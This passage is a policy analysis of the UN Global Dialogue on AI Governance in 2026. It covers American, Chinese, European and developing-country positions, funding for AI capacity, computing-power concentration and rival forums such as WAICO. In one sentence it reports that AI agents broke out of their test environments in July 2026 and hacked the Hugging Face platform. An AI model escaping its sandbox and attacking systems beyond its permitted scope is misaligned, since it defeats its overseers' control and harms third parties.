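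The claim of overreach also has a weakness. In February 2026 the American delegate urged the UN to stick to its "core missions", which she listed as peace and security, human rights, and humanitarian assistance. Human rights is one of the Dialogue's seven subjects, so even by the American list, discussing AI is partly within the UN's role. The list omits development, which is most UN members' main reason to attend.

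### Has the White House Accord changed anything?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

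With the Accord, the administration accepted that companies building advanced AI need some checks. But it left the companies in charge of those checks and gave other governments no role, so the Accord does not bring the United States any closer to the UN.

A week earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

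The next day France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel described the case in a thematic brief in September. Kratsios still warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

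That wording is slightly softer than his blanket rejection of 2025, because he objected to where dialogue might lead and not to dialogue itself. But one sentence is weak evidence of a change in position. On 2 October, three days after the Accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

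There is better evidence that Washington is flexible on narrow, practical problems. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he added that it was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The Center on International Cooperation also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington seems willing to cooperate when it can choose the partner and the problem, but it cannot choose either alone at a meeting open to 193 countries.

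### China wants the UN at the centre

In the September 2025 debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed the Dialogue and the Panel and said China supported the UN "in playing a central role in global AI governance", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He wanted countries to base norms and technical standards on broad consensus.

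The best argument for this position is that a standard for testing or labelling AI affects every country that buys the product, including the many that had no say when a few rich governments wrote it. CSIS quotes China as warning that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". The Advisory Body counted 118 countries that were part of none of seven leading initiatives, which gives that warning some support.

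Ma also criticised "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American controls on exports of advanced chips and related technology. The complaint has some force for poorer countries too, because training a thousand engineers does limited good if their country cannot buy enough chips for them to use. The United States has security reasons for its controls, which Ma did not address beyond asking countries not to overstretch the idea of national security.

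In Geneva, China's ambassador Jia Guide said digital sovereignty means that countries can choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He called the UN the "main channel" and asked for a focus on capacity-building. China had already promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

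Critics say the Dialogue benefits China. CSIS argues that Beijing uses the UN to weaken American leadership in AI and to win goodwill, especially while Washington is withdrawing from international talks. Standards that need broad agreement would reduce the influence of the United States, which has the strongest companies. A forum where each country has one voice also suits China, which has 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with roughly 75% for the United States, according to figures from the Panel's report cited by Tanner and colleagues.

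China's argument may still be right, since governments often support fair procedures that happen to help them. China has also been fairly consistent, taking a similar position at the Bletchley and Paris summits. But it is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which is hard to reconcile with calling the UN the main channel.

China has also given little sign of how much scrutiny it would accept, or whether it would accept oversight that constrains its own developers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Ma spoke of ethical norms and accountability but did not propose that outsiders test Chinese models.

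### Europe wants evidence and open participation

In the European Union's Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, put independent science first. He said the political debate on AI was moving faster than the evidence, and that governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He wanted the Panel to provide a shared factual baseline, "free of any external pressure or influence".

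When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. The Cypriot delegate said the Panel's scientific excellence and independence were essential to its legitimacy.

The EU also wants AI grounded in international human rights law, and it asked for "effective and inclusive" participation by companies, researchers and civil society. Viola argued that the Dialogue's results will matter only if a wide range of participants take part. Diplomats meeting alone would know much less, because companies run the systems and hold most of the data about them, and civil society groups often hear first from the people whom a system has harmed.

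Viola's defence of regulation was close to what Kratsios had said in India. He argued that there would be no innovation without adoption, "and no adoption without trust". Both men think people will not use AI they distrust, but they differ over how much law is needed to earn that trust. Viola thinks a single set of risk-based rules, like the EU's, also helps industry.

The EU hopes that other countries will learn from its AI Act, and Viola offered to share its experience. Companies that already follow European rules would benefit if other countries adopted similar ones. The offer is less appealing now because the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note. Other governments might take this as a warning about the burden of detailed rules, or as evidence that a regulator can correct its timetable. Helberg told an audience in Brussels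 in April 2026 that European regulation was pushing American companies away.

European governments don't want to depend on American companies either. French president Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly in September that every region should develop its own computing power and models. According to Global Times, he also wanted countries to be able to check these models themselves, without relying on a few private companies. Developing countries make the same complaint but have far less money to address it.

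### Developing countries want help as well as a seat

Speaking in Geneva for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay's delegate said AI was "first and foremost, a development issue", according to the group's published statement. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) uses almost the same words and adds that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone.

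The bloc's members expect the next divide between countries to be in the capacity to shape AI as well as to use it. A country that rents a foreign model cannot easily adapt it to local languages or check how it treats local people. If that country also lacks trained regulators, its government may be unable to enforce the AI rules it has the right to write. The bloc therefore says that principles such as transparency and human oversight "must be accompanied by concrete support".

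It asked for four things:

- permanent capacity-building, covering universities, regulators and research centres as well as short training courses
- working arrangements for voluntary financing
- a Dialogue that connects governments with partners and expertise, in addition to hosting discussions
- closer links between the Panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies

This list is more demanding than it appears because states gave the Dialogue no money and no permanent staff. Others would have to carry out nearly everything on it.

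Equal participation also depends on whether countries can afford to send delegates to Geneva. At a consultation in April 2026, the Group of 77 put travel support for delegates from developing countries ahead of its comments on the Dialogue's themes.

Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He added that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. He said the Dialogue could not succeed unless it dealt with sovereignty, security and development. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, so it can address only some of what he asked for.

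Speaking as one bloc gives developing countries more weight, but it hides large differences among them. China builds some of the world's best models, while many other members build none. The bloc objects to those with "the greatest technological capabilities" shaping governance alone, an objection that could apply to China as much as to the United States. Members also disagree about regulation. Panama told the Security Council that the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework, and Brazil's president called in 2026 for regulation of large technology companies, but the bloc's statement in Geneva included neither demand.

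### What each side means by sovereignty

All sides say they are defending sovereignty, but they use the word for different things.

| Speaker | What sovereignty over AI involves |
|---|---|
| Kratsios, United States | Owning and using the best available technology, with no international regulator |
| Jia, China | Choosing products freely, without pressure to take sides |
| Viola, EU | Building European computing capacity, with energy-efficient data centres |
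| Attaf, Algeria | Controlling national data and protecting it from cyberattacks |
| Group of 77 and China | Leaving each country room to set its own policies and priorities |

In Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg offers another American view of sovereignty. He defines "innovation sovereignty" as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, and advises countries not to try to build every part of the technology themselves.

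The Group of 77 and China, the Dialogue's largest group of supporters, called the UN the most legitimate forum for AI and asked for "full respect for national sovereignty" in the same statement. Governments that want to keep control of their own policy are unlikely to hand it to a global regulator. Their position therefore gives the United States some protection against the global regulator it says it fears.

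The sides disagree much more over dependence. Kratsios promised that American companies would build AI infrastructure that partner countries would own: "They build it; it's yours." He also announced financing programmes and technical volunteers. A government that needs a working system next year may well find this offer more attractive than another UN discussion.

But a country that owns the building still relies on foreign chips, software and updates. The South Centre warned in Geneva that developing countries risked depending on outside products, including some that companies had trained on those countries' own data. American policy can also change quickly. Kratsios reminded his audience in India that the previous administration had put their country in a second tier for AI exports, and that Trump had repealed the rule. He meant this as good news, but it also shows that a country's access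 to American AI can depend on who is president.

### Who mentions human rights?

EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights in their Geneva statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the "Group of 77 and China" bloc did not. Neither did a group of countries formed to promote cooperation on AI capacity-building.

The statements of the two largest groups support this. Viola described the EU's approach as "grounded in international human rights law" and referred separately to dignity, freedoms and the rights of children. The Group of 77 and China called for human oversight, safeguards against bias and discrimination, and respect for international law, but did not use the phrase "human rights" in their statement.

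The absence of human rights from the Group of 77's statement is weak evidence of what its members think. The bloc's more than 130 countries have to agree on its text, so a phrase can disappear because a few of them dislike it. The clearest example is Uruguay, whose delegation read out the bloc's statement but included human rights in its own. In the 2025 Security Council debate, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia, all members of the bloc, also called for AI that respects human rights.

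Respect for international law includes respect for the human rights treaties a state has joined, so a lawyer could argue that the bloc included human rights without naming them.

The omission is still some evidence of the bloc's priorities. Its statement runs to more than 1,000 words and covers energy, data as a resource for development, and tolerance online, so the drafters could easily have added two more words. Either they did not think the phrase important or they could not agree on it.

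China's foreign ministry did not mention human rights in its account of Jia's speech, but that account is only two paragraphs long, so the omission is much weaker evidence. Ma had told the Security Council that AI must respect "human dignity, rights and interests".

The choice of words could matter in a negotiation, because a state that monitors its critics has a reason to prefer language about bias and discrimination to language about human rights. Bias and discrimination are often faults in a product, so a government can condemn them without criticising itself. Human rights language also covers what governments do with AI. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet, warned of unlawful surveillance and censorship when it asked for a Dialogue based on human rights law, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance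 at UN dialogue*.

### Where the positions could meet

Protecting children is probably the easiest area for governments to start cooperating on. Viola devoted a long passage to it, and Kratsios listed it among the aims of American AI policy. The G7, which includes the United States, called in June 2026 for AI systems suited to children's ages and for coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual images of children. Governments could agree to share what works without giving the UN any new power.

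Cyberattacks and deepfakes are also promising topics for coordination. Both are on Helberg's list of harms that might justify it, and Viola asked for faster information-sharing on the most advanced AI. The deal between the United States and China suggests that even rivals see some use in talking about incidents, though Washington might still insist on having those talks outside the UN.

European governments want the Panel's scientists to be free of political pressure, while China has asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" in its work. This dispute looks easier to settle than it sounds, because governments could suggest which questions the Panel studies and leave the answers entirely to the scientists. The Panel has already said it is open to new tasks.

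Countries that agree on a subject can still disagree on a text. In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI and on support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's committee on economic and development questions approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

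The United States and the EU objected for different reasons. American diplomats said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates they had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the New York session.

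The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for the Dialogue. Many of the governments that opposed the draft had welcomed the Dialogue itself, and Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft some votes. But the vote shows that the consensus of August 2025 can easily break when one country tries to add to it.

Other differences will be very hard to resolve. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, which the United States has repeatedly rejected, both before and after Geneva. Careful wording could only hide that disagreement. Developing countries want lasting support through the UN, including money for computing power, whereas the United States prefers to finance purchases of American technology through its own programmes. The United States is also unlikely to discuss its controls on chip exports in a forum where China is asking it to lift them.

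## Can it help countries that lack computing power and skills?

The Dialogue can bring these countries together with possible donors, but it has no money or computers to offer. Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for computing power and skills. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have pledged anything to it. A network of training centres and an online hub of UN tools have made more progress, partly because they need much less money.

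Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, probably because most of them buy AI from abroad and have few staff who can judge it. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) reports that 59% of UN members, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. Microsoft president Brad Smith told the Geneva session that 27% of people in richer countries and 15% in poorer ones used AI, and that the gap was growing (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*).

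### How concentrated is computing power?

The Panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers. China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that developers use to train and run models.

The figures appear to come from a dataset that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes. Its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, gives the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025. The researchers relied on public information, so the dataset omits whatever companies and governments do not disclose. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster computing power. It includes less than 4% of Google's own AI chips and about 2% of the chips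 that Nvidia designed for sale in China.

Counting the missing Google chips would probably raise the American share, and counting the missing Nvidia chips would raise China's, so the errors may partly cancel out. Epoch AI thinks the overall distribution is broadly representative. But it has since retired the dataset, and its *GPU clusters* warns that countries' shares may change dramatically.

Other measures give different results. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compares the electrical capacity of AI data centres, including those companies have announced for 2030. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, puts China ahead of the United States, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025).

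| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Electrical capacity of AI data centres expected by 2030 | 73% | 5% |
| CAICT's estimate of "intelligent computing capacity" | 31% | 39% |

These estimates differ on which country leads, and China's 5% may be too low because its companies disclose fewer of their plans. The difference matters little to low-income countries, because more than 190 countries share between 10% and 30% of the total, depending on the estimate.

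None of the measures shows who can use the chips. A researcher in Nairobi can rent a GPU in Virginia, and a data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company. Renting is often cheaper than building, but the supplier can raise the price or end the service, and a foreign government can restrict it.

### Access to AI and the capacity to shape it

A country has access to AI when its people can use AI products. It has capacity when it can also adapt or build systems, run them on computers it can rely on, and regulate them. The Panel divides capacity into infrastructure, talent, and the government's ability to understand and guide AI.

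A health ministry with access alone can buy a chatbot for rural clinics and switch it on, but its staff need capacity to test the chatbot's answers in local languages, adapt the model to local diseases, keep patients' records in the country and reject the product if it performs badly. The language tests matter because, as the Panel found, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

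Many of the obstacles, such as poor internet access and weak schooling, have little to do with AI. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. They also cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Skilled people often emigrate, so a country that pays for advanced courses may be training staff for companies abroad.

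A finance minister could reasonably ask whether the money would do more good in schools or power stations. Guterres argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that will affect the economy for decades, so cutting investment in it now would be short-sighted. That is a good argument for spending something on AI, but it does not show that AI is the best use of any extra money a poor country has.

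### The 2025 financing report

In the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building. He published them in July 2025, in the financing report.

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable connections, little computing power and very few experts. Those in tier 1 have basic computing facilities, often at a university, and are trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Those in tier 4 train their own large models. Private investors rarely fund the bottom two tiers because the returns are too low for the risk, so he wanted grants to go there first.

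The goal for tier 0 countries is a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, plus a national strategy and links to other countries. He estimated that an initial $1–3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The report contains no cost per country, so the total is hard to check.

He suggested several ways to raise the money, and each has a difficulty.

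| Source | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and foundations | They give grants to a common fund | Many governments are short of money |
| Technology platforms | They donate perhaps 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions | Raising $1 billion would take $2–10 trillion of transactions |
| Digital asset exchanges | They make small voluntary contributions | An exchange that pays has higher costs than one that does not |
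| AI development bonds | Investors pay now, and donor governments repay them over many years | Donors first have to make binding pledges |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if the country invests the same amount in AI | The country cannot spend the savings on anything else |

Guterres compared the platforms' contribution to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years. The platforms would also be free to stop contributing, whereas governments can make passengers pay the ticket charge.

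Several funds for AI have already been announced. In early 2025, participants at a summit in Rwanda resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for Africa. Guterres noted that several such funds had no clearly identified source of money. He calculated that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

### The Global Fund for AI is still a proposal

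The main proposal in the financing report was a Global Fund for AI. Donors, UN agencies and recipient countries would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would close once it met its goals. Guterres based part of the design on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays out as countries meet agreed targets and has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002.

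Guterres has promoted the idea since the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News (2026). This is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, of which there are very few. The biggest companies could afford the fund, but the comparison gives them no particular reason to pay for it.

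On 6 July 2026, Guterres told the Geneva session that he would "shortly" submit his recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly. Five months later, he does not appear to have done so. The South Centre was still asking governments in Geneva to establish the "proposed" fund.

The United Nations' online progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists the Compact's request for financing options as "Completed". Guterres did deliver the report, but a reader could easily assume that the financing had followed.

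Leaders returned to the subject in November 2026 at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Participants urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more, and proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua reported no funding pledges. Regional pools are sensible because a small country with its own chips would often leave them idle. Neighbours could also put the computers wherever electricity is most reliable, although the host could then cut the others off.

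The fund is also about to lose its main supporter. Guterres is stepping down after ten years in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The next Secretary-General will inherit an unfunded proposal and could easily drop it.

### The Network and the Resource Hub

Guterres's other proposal has moved faster. In the financing report, he invited states to create centres for exchange and cooperation and offer them to a UN-supported network, now called the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. By July 2026, more than 20 states, including China, had nominated centres, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

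A state can nominate a centre that it already runs and pays for, which makes the Network much easier to start than the Fund. It also makes the number of nominations a poor measure of how much new help there will be. The Network could be quite useful for training regulators and sharing data, but a member centre would still need money to buy chips for anyone else.

There is also little evidence on which training works. In the financing report, Guterres praised a German course for officials and wrote that over 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret, since one official does not implement a national strategy alone. He gave neither the number of graduates nor a comparison with countries that sent nobody.

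The UN AI Resource Hub is a catalogue meant to bring the UN's AI tools together in one place. Officials launched it in Geneva on 7 July 2026, according to Richardson, who attended for the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious network. UN staff had counted 508 AI tools in use across the organisation, many of them hard to find and some duplicating others. The Hub could save a small ministry weeks of asking different agencies for help, but it does not add to the help available. UN agencies may be its main users, because it also aims to help them learn from each other.

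### What could the fund buy for one country?

Guterres wanted to start with the poorest and most vulnerable countries, and the UN's categories for such countries include 92 member states. If the fund raised $3 billion and divided it equally among them, each would receive about $33 million over the full two to four years.

Suppose one low-income country spends half of this on a computing centre and half on training. Microsoft paid about $10 billion for 462,000 advanced GPUs, or about $21,600 each, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. A small buyer might pay more, and newer chips have different prices. This estimate also assumes that chips make up half the cost of the centre, that they are in use half the time, and that a year's training costs $20,000 per person. The results give only a rough sense of scale.

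| | Fund of $1 billion | Fund of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The country's share | $11 million | $33 million |
| GPUs it could buy | 125 | 375 |
| Computing time per year | 0.5 million GPU hours | 1.6 million GPU hours |
| People it could train for a year | 270 | 800 |

Shikoh Gitau, a computer scientist, has estimated that all of Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI*. One country's 375 chips would cover almost two thirds of that. The estimate seems low for a continent of well over a billion people, and may reflect only what researchers and companies are ready to use today. If so, a lack of trained people and workable projects may limit many countries as much as a lack of chips.

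With 375 GPUs, a university could adapt an existing open model to local languages or test products before the government buys them, but it could not compete with the leading developers. Microsoft's purchase was more than 1,200 times larger, and Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a single leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, a third of the fund.

Private investors put nearly $500 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Guterres. At that rate, they spend as much as the fund's $3 billion in a little over two days, and as much as one country's $33 million in about 35 minutes. The fund could give many countries a start, but it could not noticeably change the shares of computing power that the Panel reported.

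The centre would also have running costs after the grant ended. The Tony Blair Institute reports that countries in sub-Saharan Africa have an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, so the country might have to spend part of its share on backup power. The chips would need replacing within several years. Guterres expected countries to qualify for development loans by then, but a loan for a computing centre is only worth taking if enough people use the centre.

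### Is wider access the likeliest subject for commitments?

The three legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! argued that universal access to AI is the one recurring theme in governments' Geneva statements that "could actually deliver some commitments". It fits the UN's work on development and does not divide countries the way human rights do. The scholars' idea of universal access included governments' ability to set conditions on how people get it.

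There is demand for help with access to AI. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, and equitable access was one of the prominent issues, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The centre's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested an "AI Capacity and Access Framework" as an outcome of the first two Dialogues.

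But governments can easily agree that people should have access, because most of them would not have to pay for it. Any government can keep a promise on human rights by changing its own conduct, but only a few governments and companies can supply computing power, and the countries asking for it are mostly not among them. The scholars' argument therefore depends on the donors, who have so far offered the UN fund nothing.

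The Dialogue cannot make companies or governments pay because, as the Global Network Initiative objects, the UN has no authority to turn such discussions into enforceable commitments. This is a serious limit, but a company or government could still voluntarily announce a contribution at the Dialogue and pay it through the Network or directly to another country.

Help in kind looks more likely than cash. In the financing report, Guterres described companies supplying computing credits or training cheaply, without making a profit, and gaining new customers and potential recruits in return. But such credits can leave a country's developers dependent on one supplier, and companies may hire away the people they train. Civil society groups from developing countries raised related concerns about corporate concentration during the Geneva session, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for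 greater equity in international AI governance*. Recipients could reduce their dependence on one supplier by asking for credits that work with several.

Another objection is that wider access spreads risk. The Panel found that developing countries are especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have fewer means of limiting the damage. Safeguards designed elsewhere may also miss local crimes, such as a mobile payment scam in an East African language.

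Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, suit poorer countries well because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot withdraw the model. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop the misuse. The Panel expects this risk to matter more as open models become capable enough to threaten national infrastructure.

This is a reason to fund safeguards along with access, but not a good reason to withhold access. People in poorer countries already use AI, and criminals can download open models whether or not the UN expands access. However, donors may prefer to fund computers over regulators' salaries because computers are easier to publicize.

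Safety tests in more languages would be a good place to start. The Panel reported that over 1,000 languages now have the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems, and Costa Rica's minister asked in Geneva for more of them to be covered by safety tests. These would cost far less than a data centre, and governments could use them to check the foreign AI products their people already rely on.

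## What does it add to the forums that already exist?

The Dialogue adds a regular meeting on AI governance that every UN member can attend without joining anything or choosing a side. Other forums were already discussing most of its subjects. Two more forums have appeared since its launch, one led by the United States and the other by China.

| Forum | Members | Do companies take part? | What it produces | Is it binding? | Latest position |
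|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Yes, as stakeholders | A summary by the Co-Chairs | No | Meets next on 3–4 May 2027 |
| OECD's AI work | 38 member countries, plus others that support its AI principles | Yes, in expert groups | Principles, data and a classification of AI incidents | No | Encouraging wider use of its incident classification |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Seven countries and the EU | Yes, developers report on their own practices | A code of conduct and company reports | No | Reporting rules updated in May 2026 |
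| AI summits, Bletchley to New Delhi | Governments invited by each host | Yes | Declarations and company pledges | No | New Delhi summit held in February 2026 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Countries in Europe and elsewhere that ratify it | Only as observers during drafting | A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for countries that ratify it | European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify it |
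| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members in November 2026 | Not as members or observers | A founding agreement, with training and standards work planned | The agreement is a treaty, but it mainly sets up the organisation | China ratified in November 2026; still being set up |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | Yes, in supply-chain projects | A declaration, summits and some project funding | No | Call for funding proposals issued in July 2026 |

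Only the Council of Europe's convention sets binding rules on how people use AI. The council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention's text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Countries outside Europe can join, and several helped write it. Most developing countries did not, so to join they would have to accept a finished text on human rights. Governments' statements in Geneva differed on that subject.

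The G7 has much closer contact with AI companies than the Dialogue does. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, France, leaders discussed regulation over lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, Tanner and colleagues report. An executive can explain far more over lunch than in a three-minute statement to the Dialogue. Developers that take part in the G7's Hiroshima process also publish reports on how they manage risk, which nobody has asked them to do for the Dialogue. But the G7 leaders may be losing interest in the process. Their Évian texts did not mention it, although their ministers had discussed updating its reporting rules only weeks earlier.

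### The ITU's AI Governance Dialogue is a different meeting

The ITU helped run the Dialogue's first session in July 2026. It had already held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva on 10 July 2025 and a similar event in 2024, both alongside its AI for Good summit. The two Dialogues have almost identical names, so it is easy to attribute a statement from one to the other.

Majed Al Mesmar, head of the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, co-chaired the 2025 meeting. It took place almost seven weeks before the General Assembly created the Dialogue. The Panel did not exist yet, so the meeting had no report from it, and states had not asked the co-chairs to seek common understandings.

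The conclusions were very similar, though. In *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) began by calling for a move from high-level declarations to practical implementation. Tammsaar made much the same point when he closed the UN session a year later. Both pairs of co-chairs also wanted more capacity in poorer countries, wide participation and rules that work together.

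The ITU's co-chairs went further in some ways. Their ten points covered AI's environmental footprint, protocols for auditing AI systems, and the governance of computing power and large models, none of which appears in the four areas of convergence from 2026. But Al Mesmar and Bouverot were describing their own "vision", while López and Tammsaar had the harder task of judging where governments agreed. Still, a delegate who attended both meetings would probably have heard little new at the second.

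The ITU's co-chairs also reported more than ten thousand participants from around 170 countries, although that figure probably covers the whole summit. The UN session drew delegations from a similar number of countries, 163, so the Dialogue's wide attendance was less new to Geneva than some of the speeches there suggested.

### How the World AI Cooperation Organization began

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025, a month before the Assembly created the Dialogue. President Xi Jinping took up the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the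 World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced that it would join.

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue's first session closed, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

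China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that 38 countries had become founding members, that China was the first of them to ratify, and that it would keep working to get the organisation running (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, in Chinese).

Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and spoke in Shanghai the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He had promised countries much the same when he launched the Dialogue. Guterres evidently preferred to treat WAICO as a partner, and he had little to gain from criticising an organisation that so many developing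 countries had just joined.

### A competitor for the same countries

WAICO sits outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It will have a Council of members to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists three priorities:

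- capacity-building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
- supporting the UN, including by helping to carry out the Compact

WAICO's functions also include harmonising technical standards, making AI products interoperable and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Capacity, interoperability and open source are among the seven subjects states gave the Dialogue.

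The overlap makes WAICO the Dialogue's most direct competitor for developing countries' time. In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China asked for permanent capacity-building and a workable way to finance it. WAICO may be better able than the Dialogue to provide both, because it will have a permanent secretariat and the backing of a government with money and a domestic AI industry.

But China has not promised much so far. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If these were split equally among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to a small country's regulator, but not to its whole AI workforce. It is also unclear who will pay for WAICO's other work.

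*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, collects comments on the organization (WAICO). Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks China wants to use WAICO to normalize a model of AI governance with strong state control of information. He argues that institutions that train officials and set standards gradually shape what other countries regard as best practice. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly relabels help that China already gives to individual countries, but adds that it may give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions".

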